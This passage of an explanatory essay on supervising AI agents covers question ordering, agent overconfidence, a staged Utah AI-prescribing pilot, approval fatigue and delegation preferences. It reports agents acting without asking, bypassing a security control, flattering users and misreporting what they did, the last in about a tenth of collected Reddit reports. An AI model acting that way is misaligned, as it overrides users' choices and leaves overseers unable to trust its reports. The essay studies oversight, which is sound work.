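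When one person oversees several agents, answering one agent's question also delays the others. For example, while the user tells one coding agent which time zone defines a business day, another may be waiting to learn whether customers can combine two discounts. Wang and colleagues prove that no method that scores each agent separately gives the best order of questions. Their method, which estimates how pairs of tasks delay each other, had an average cost 18 to 31% lower than three standard rules in 864 simulated cases. Their model assumes that the user always answers correctly and that the agents know their chances of finding an answer, but neither assumption is safe in practice.

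### Can the agent's own confidence serve as p?

The simplest way to get p would be to have the agent estimate it. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent running on the same model estimated the chance of success, either before work began or after reviewing the finished code. The AUC here is the probability that a randomly chosen success got a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure.

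| Model | Actual success | Average estimate after review | AUC before work | AUC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Using such figures in the asking rule would be expensive. Gemini's estimates before work began averaged 99%. If a question cost $1 and a failure cost $40, Gemini would usually have acted alone under the rule, at an average cost of about $31 per task.

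A developer can correct overconfidence by rescaling the estimates to match past results. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this reduced the average gap between stated confidence and actual success from 0.42 to 0.01. But rescaling doesn't change the order of the tasks, so the AUC stays at 0.58. Nearly every task would get an estimate of around 35%, which is accurate on average but gives the agent little basis for deciding which tasks to ask about. Three-quarters of the way through the work, Claude's average estimate had fallen to 17%, but it was about equally low for successes and failures, so its doubt wasn't informative either.

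Telling the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat. The share of failed tasks given a confidence of 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%. For Claude and Gemini, confidence also fell more on failed tasks than on successful ones, though 100 tasks were too few for that difference to be statistically significant.

Models were still overconfident as of October 2026. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to predict their success on command-line tasks before starting, and all of them were overconfident, by 13 to 41 percentage points. GLM-5.2 was the least overconfident, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B was the most. Training may help. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded small models for confidence that matched the outcome, and their estimates became a usable early warning of which tasks they would fail. However, the models did not clearly learn to predict which of several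 attempts at the same task would fail.

These experiments measured whether agents complete tasks, not whether they decide as a particular person would. In the study of personalised judges, agreement with people's own preferences rose above 80% when the model was confident, still far below 97.5%. For now, the agent's record on held-out cases of the same kind gives a better estimate of p than its stated confidence does.

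### Releasing an agent in stages

An agent that does well on past cases can start real work under supervision that loosens as its record grows. Another prescribing pilot in Utah, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne, began on 5 October 2026 and follows this pattern. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes the pilot's three stages.

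| Stage | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| Approve all | First 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before it reaches the patient |
| Review afterwards | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case after the fact, at least weekly |
| Sample | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every escalation or side effect |

To move to the next stage, the system needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must also last at least four weeks, and the second at least eight.

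These conditions are weaker than they sound. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious event, the true rate of such events could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or 0.6% if there are none among 500. In the first stage, an absence of serious events also reveals little about the AI, because physicians should stop a dangerous prescription before it can harm anyone. The number of dangerous prescriptions they stopped would be more useful. In *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*, Nolla's medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL that the company had tested over 10,000 cases beforehand but that the first hundred patients were still "really critically important". He did not say how many errors the earlier test had found.

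Acne creams are a sensible place to start because mistakes are rarely serious. The state's twelve-month agreement with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), also forbids the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm. This gives Nolla a reason to be careful, because it decides when its system should consult a doctor and bears some of the loss if the system fails to do so. When a personal agent fails to ask, much of the loss falls on the user.

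The woman with the late supplier could use the same stages. At first she approves every email. Later the agent sends routine ones and she reads them that evening, which works only for mistakes she can still repair the next day. Finally she reads one in ten, plus anything that draws a complaint. Requests for extra time might reach the last stage while cancellations stay in the first, and everything should move back a stage when the agent switches to a new model. Even in the first stage, she should decide some cases before looking at the draft, because people tend to be swayed by what their agent proposes.

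A sample is better for noticing that the agent's work is getting worse than for catching rare errors. If 2 of 200 emails in a month contain a serious mistake, a random sample of 20 has only about a 19% chance of including at least one of them.

### How do people supervise agents in practice?

Asking the user to approve every action works only if she reads what she approves. *SAFETY SENTRY* (2026) cites a long line of human-factors research warning that frequent confirmation prompts lead to alarm fatigue, where people stop paying attention to warnings, and automation bias, where they accept a machine's output without checking it. It is unclear how often users of personal agents approve mistakes this way. A specific request, such as "Tell Tom we're cancelling order 418, worth $6,000?", is probably harder to approve absent-mindedly than "Are you sure?"

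Agents can also tire their users with reports. Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people who were new to agents use Operator and Manus to plan holidays, make slides or budget $2,000. The participants were generally impressed, but the agents overwhelmed them with communication and acted as though they had already earned users' trust. Not every error calls for an interruption. *When to Intervene?* (2026) describes a web agent that clicked the address bar instead of the departure field and then recovered without help.

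Users seem to mind it more when agents ask too little than when they ask too much. In the Reddit reports collected by Mittal and colleagues, agents took consequential steps without asking in 276 cases and asked unnecessarily in 81. In a follow-up survey, 73 experienced users rated the seriousness of 23 kinds of failure out of 5. Unnecessary questions were among the lowest at 1.9, while bypassing a security control scored 4.2.

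The survey also found that people tended to expect more serious kinds of failure to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). These ratings are impressions and don't measure what people actually notice, and only 14 to 17 people rated each kind. Still, the finding is a reason not to rely on a feeling that the agent has been doing well. The participants' poor memory for failures is another. When asked to recall a failure, only 36 of the 73 described a specific example, and 9 of the 23 kinds never came up. But when they read concrete scenarios, at least one participant had experienced each kind. Nobody had mentioned excessive flattery unprompted, for example, but it was familiar to 13 of the 16 people asked about it.

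A user would therefore do better to keep a written log of errors than to rely on her memory. She should also check the sent email or changed file itself rather than the agent's summary, because about a tenth of the Reddit reports were about agents that misreported what they had done.

### What do people want to hand over?

In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) asked 289 American adults how much of various tasks they would want an AI to do if it could do them completely. Each person rated nine of 45 tasks. They answered "the entire amount" 15% of the time and "none" 16% of the time. They were keenest to hand over communication, where 25% of answers were "the entire amount", and least keen to hand over mental health and emotional support, where 32% were "none". Trust in the AI was strongly associated with wanting more automation, but concern about privacy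 was not, once the researchers allowed for other factors.

When participants described how the AI should work, many wanted it to do much of a task and leave the final decision to them. One wanted it to find appointment times but "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment". Wheeler and colleagues call this bounded autonomy. The evidence for it is limited, because only 8.8% of the descriptions explicitly mentioned review, approval or a final say. Some people may have assumed they would have the final say, and those who wanted no automation were not asked. All the participants had used AI before and 62% viewed it positively, so the general public may be more cautious.

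People may not prefer the kind of help that earns them most. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a trading game in groups of three, exchanging coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they could use or ignore on every turn. An adviser suggested moves, a coach commented on the player's own plan, and a delegate, if used, acted for the player, who couldn't veto its moves. Afterwards, 44% said they would choose the adviser again, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach, while 21% wanted none of them.

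Groups earned most when a delegate was available, achieving about 62% of the maximum possible gain, compared with 56% with a coach, 54% with an adviser and 54% without AI. The evidence for the delegate's advantage over no AI is suggestive at best. The difference was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033) but not after correction for testing three kinds of help (p = 0.10), and the groups without AI came from an earlier experiment, so the comparison wasn't randomized.

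Zhu and colleagues attribute the gap to a "human filter". Players with an adviser changed 29% of the offers it suggested, and about half of those changes made the trade smaller. But this can't fully explain the gap, because completed trades that began with an AI-assisted offer created almost the same gain with an adviser (3.20) as with a delegate (3.29). The difference was larger for trades that began with an offer made without AI, which gained 2.68 when the adviser was available and 3.11 when the delegate was. The delegates may have improved the market for everyone, or better players may have chosen to play for themselves when the alternative was a delegate. The adviser and coach were also at a disadvantage, because waiting for the AI took about ten seconds of each player's 60-second turn.

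The game also gave every player the same aim, to maximise the value of their chips, so the AI didn't need to know anything about the person it was helping. When a user changes a personal agent's offer, she may be correcting the agent's mistake about what she wants. For example, she might accept a smaller trade if it seems fairer.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise called a veto window, in which the agent holds each action for a set time and then carries it out unless the user objects. The user keeps some control without having to answer every question. But if she is in a meeting while an email to a supplier is waiting, her silence doesn't mean she approves, so a veto window suits actions she could undo afterwards.
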